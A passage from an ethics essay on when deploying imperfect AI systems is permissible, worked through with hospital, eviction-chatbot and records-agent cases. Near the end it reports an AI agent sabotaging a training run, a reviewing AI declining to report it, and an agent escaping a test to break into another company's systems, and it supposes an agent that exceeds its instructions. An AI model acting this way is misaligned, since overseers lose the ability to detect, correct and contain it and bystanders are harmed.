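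The choice of baseline matters most over a series of releases. If a developer allows each model to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the permitted risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times its starting level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. A developer can avoid this by comparing every model in the series with the same baseline, fixed at a stated date. Comparing a model with its latest rival still helps predict what difference its release will make, but it shouldn't be the only test.

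### A system, a task, a group and a period

*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* argues that distrust properly concerns the use of a system in a particular social setting, rather than the system alone. Permission to deploy should be just as specific. The hospital's board might approve one version of the software for twelve months, for use in judging whether adults outside the minority group should have chemotherapy. The hospital would need a new decision from the board before using it on children or installing a major update.

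Deciding how finely to divide the patients is harder. Suppose the hospital sorted all 100,000 at random into 1,000 groups of 100, and every patient had the same 1 per cent chance of an error. About three groups would have five or more errors by luck alone, and five is the doctors' average for a group of that size. Withdrawing the system from those groups would be pointless, because other groups would be the unlucky ones next year. The hospital does have reason to expect the minority group's result to recur, because members of that group rarely appear in the training records.

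Some real differences will occur in groups too small for the differences to be measured. A contractualist who cares about each person's prospects may want the hospital to look for them anyway, while someone who adds up benefits will stop looking when the search uses more resources than it saves.

### Who has to show what

The hospital should have to produce the evidence, including evidence about its doctors, because it chooses to impose the risk and holds the records. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that organisations often lack correct answers for checking either the new system or the process it would replace, especially when everyone assumes by convention that the old process is safe. For example, if a doctor decides against chemotherapy, nobody sees what it would have done for the patient. A board that requires evidence only about the new system protects the hospital's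 existing practice, including its mistakes.

The board must also decide how to account for uncertainty. If the system makes 10 errors on 1,000 test patients, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, entirely below the doctors' 5 per cent. But if only 100 of the test patients belong to the minority group and the system misjudges seven of them, the interval for the group runs from about 3 to 14 per cent. The system might err less often than the doctors on these patients, or nearly three times as often.

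Someone who maximises expected value would use a best estimate of the error rate, perhaps 7 per cent. A more cautious board would plan for a rate closer to 14 per cent. Caution is easier to defend when the people at risk gain nothing from the switch, or when the harm would be irreparable. But rejecting every uncertain system would leave patients with doctors who may be worse. Gathering more evidence is often the best option. With 140 errors among 2,000 members of the group, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 8 per cent, and the board could conclude that the doctors were better for that group.

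Ignorance excuses a deployer only if the deployer could not reasonably have found out more. Rathkopf and Heinrichs use the term "benighting omission" for a failure to make an inquiry that would have relieved someone's ignorance. They find no such omission behind strange errors. But an ordinary audit would have revealed one group's higher error rate, so a hospital that skipped the audit could not use ignorance as an excuse.

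### Users, subjects and bystanders

*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* uses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. People take a risk when harm may follow from their own decision, and face a danger when the harm may come from outside. A sailor who chooses to cross pirate waters takes a risk, but a slave whose master forces him to sail faces a danger. Likewise, professionals who use AI take a risk, while the people their decisions affect face a danger.

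An account of permissible deployment should therefore distinguish between a system's users, the people it is used to make decisions about, and bystanders. The oncologist is a user, so she needs to know the system's limits and be free to overrule it. The patient, whom the decision is about, needs to know that a machine took part and to have a way to refuse its use or contest the result. A bystander might be someone with another illness who waits longer for a hospital bed because use of the system has led to other people getting chemotherapy they didn't need. Nobody can ask for his consent beforehand, so a public body has to be able to object on his behalf.

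The net-benefit test and Hansson's test disagree about whether gains to one of these people can justify losses to another.

### Duties that continue after deployment

Whether the hospital may deploy the system should depend partly on what it does afterwards. It has to tell patients about the system, keep measuring the system's errors and be able to withdraw it. If the hospital rechecks 1,000 judgements each month and the error rate is still 1 per cent, it should find about ten mistakes. Finding 25 would almost certainly mean that something had changed. The hospital could decide in advance to suspend the system if it finds 25 mistakes in a month, so that managers aren't tempted to explain them away.

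Withdrawal also requires an alternative to the system. A hospital that has dismissed all its oncologists cannot suspend the system without leaving patients untreated. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that comparing an open-weight model with others at release does not settle how much harm it could do later. A developer that gives up the power to withdraw a model should need better evidence before releasing it.

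Someone also has to be answerable for what the system does. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that organisations can delegate work to people partly because people know they could lose their jobs, or worse, if they misuse their authority. An AI system has no career to protect, and if it causes harm, the consequences fall on the people and organisations responsible for it. The law can give a company a reason to be careful by making it pay for harm, but that liability affects the system only through what the company does to it.

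DeBardeleben concludes that companies must act on their responsibility before the system acts. They should give it only the permissions it needs, have someone else approve sensitive actions, keep records that nobody can alter, and maintain a way to stop it from outside. How much control they need depends on what the system can change and how hard the change is to undo.

This argument fits autonomous agents better than the diagnostic system. Having too little to fear is rarely why doctors misjudge patients, so the machine's lack of fear explains little about its errors. The hospital still needs a named person who will investigate those errors, explain them to patients and arrange compensation.

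Douglas and colleagues hold that a decision-maker's ethical responsibilities can prevent dependence from becoming domination. This seems too optimistic if nobody can enforce those responsibilities. They quote the political theorist Frank Lovett's definition, under which power is arbitrary unless effective and commonly known rules constrain it. A regulator who can shut the system down may provide such a rule, but a hospital director's conscience does not.

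### What trustworthiness is for

For each role, an account must also specify what follows if a system fails a standard of trust. Trustworthiness may be a necessary condition for a system that sentences defendants, if defendants have a claim to be sentenced by someone who can respond to them. In other roles, the failure may be a reason against deployment that benefits can outweigh, or only evidence that the system will do harm. People who disagree about whether patients have a claim to a human doctor will disagree about which of these applies to a hospital's system, even if they agree on all the figures on its performance.

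If failing the standard matters only as evidence, good results with new patients can largely replace that evidence. But an agent that keeps getting new kinds of tasks never builds up such a record, so signs of dishonesty or disobedience should still count heavily against it.

Some definitions of trust leave trustworthiness no separate role in an account of permissible deployment. DeBardeleben defines trust as willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and bounded the risk. On that definition, the board must settle most of the question of whether to deploy the system before it can decide whether to trust it.

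### Three deployments

The hospital has a good case for assigning doctors to the minority group and the system to everyone else, because nobody's chance of an error would rise. The contract should let the hospital switch when the better system arrives. Patients should be able to refuse the system, and the hospital should keep enough oncologists to take over. If the hospital cannot afford separate treatment for the group, whether deployment is permissible depends on which theory of risk is right.

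Suppose that 1,000 tenants in a city receive eviction notices each year and have 14 days to reply to the court. A free legal clinic helps 200 of them, and 180 of those reply properly. The other 800 cannot afford a lawyer, and only 240 of them reply properly. A charity wants to offer these 800 a chatbot. With its help, 480 would reply properly, but 30 tenants who would have replied properly on their own would miss the deadline because the chatbot gave them the wrong date.

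The charity has a strong case for helping, but the fact that the chatbot is better than no help does not justify the 30 missed deadlines if the charity could prevent them at no extra cost. It might have a lawyer enter the official deadlines by hand. It should also test the chatbot on questions tenants really ask, not only on a law exam. Permission should cover forms and deadlines in this city until the law changes, but not advice on whether to accept a settlement. The charity should warn visitors from elsewhere that other rules apply, send difficult cases to the clinic, and make someone responsible for corrections.

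The chatbot doesn't need goodwill to state a deadline correctly. But a tenant may assume it owes her a lawyer's loyalty and tell it about income she has hidden from the authorities. Before she types anything, the charity must tell her who can read the conversation.

The last case is a company that wants an AI agent to tidy its customer records and knows that the agent exceeds its instructions in about one task in 1,000. At 200 tasks a day, that is about one unauthorised action every five days. If the agent can only draft changes for a clerk to approve, the company may well be able to use it. If the agent can act directly, a reviewer who stops nine out of ten unauthorised actions would still miss about seven a year. The company can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it cannot take back a customer's medical details once the agent has emailed them to a stranger. It should therefore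 not let the agent send such data without approval, however much time that would save.

The reviewer also has to be independent. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. A second AI system reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

Such agents pose the greatest risk to bystanders. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without anyone directing each one, but OpenAI had instructed it to attempt advanced attacks, weakened its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. A company that knows its agent oversteps can't claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. It should use a safer agent or human staff unless its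 controls would still protect bystanders when the agent disobeys.

### An excuse for developers?

Critics may fear that if an untrustworthy system can be permissible to deploy, developers will claim this exception for every bad system they want to sell. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes a similar complaint about marginal risk, which it calls an excuse to keep building dangerous AI. Its example is a careless laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a pandemic, or about 11 per cent a year. The laboratory could not defend itself by pointing out that others were just as careless.

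Comparing a deployment with what would happen without it can also make a large danger look small. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2 per cent. If one developer withdrew, it would still be 96 per cent, so each could claim to add only 3.2 percentage points to the risk.

GovAI reports that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's risk assessment for considering what a model adds to the tools already available, which makes the assessment depend partly on how much risk other companies tolerate.

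Under the six-part account, a developer can fail in several ways besides doing worse than its rivals. If the limit on the risk of disaster were 1 per cent, each of the three developers in the example would exceed it, whatever the others did. Relying on the word "trustworthy" would not prevent abuse either, since Starke and Ienca report that sceptics already worry about trust being misused for ethics-washing.

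The critics have a stronger case if developers apply the test themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management, on its current path, will suit the routines of large technology companies without reducing harm enough. Every part of the account requires judgement, so outsiders should check the most dangerous deployments. Lawmakers may also need rules that are blunter than moral ones. A speed limit, for example, forbids some safe driving, but the police can enforce it.

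### A lower standard for poor people?

If AI systems are judged against whatever people have now, those with the worst services will get the worst AI. A chatbot that would be unacceptable for a tenant with a lawyer becomes acceptable for a tenant without one. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar division in counselling, where richer people get both human and AI help and poorer people mostly get AI alone. It argues that this shifts risk from institutions to isolated users, who have to work out for themselves which advice is good.

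What an AI system should be compared with depends on who is deploying it. A small charity that can't afford anything better than a legal chatbot may compare it with no help at all. A government with a duty to provide tenants with legal aid should compare the chatbot with the service it owes them, because its own failure is part of the reason they have no lawyer. If it isn't going to provide that service, it should still offer the chatbot rather than nothing, but the tenants would still have a legitimate complaint about the lack of lawyers.

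The standard of evidence should not be lower for poorer patients or tenants. They need to know how often a system is wrong at least as much as wealthier people do, because they are less able to pay for a second opinion or recover from a bad decision.

A new service can also make existing ones worse. In *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a study in Latin America, participants worried that AI would replace formal health care or reduce access to it. The study also found that AI could help people access formal care, for instance by easing their anxieties and preparing them for appointments.

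If the city keeps the clinic open alongside the chatbot, 660 of the 1,000 tenants will reply properly, compared with 420 now. If the city replaces the clinic with the chatbot, and the clinic's clients do as well with the chatbot as other tenants do, the total will be 600. That is still more than now, but only 120 of the clinic's 200 clients will reply properly, down from 180. The city could not justify the closure to those clients by pointing out that other tenants used to have no help.
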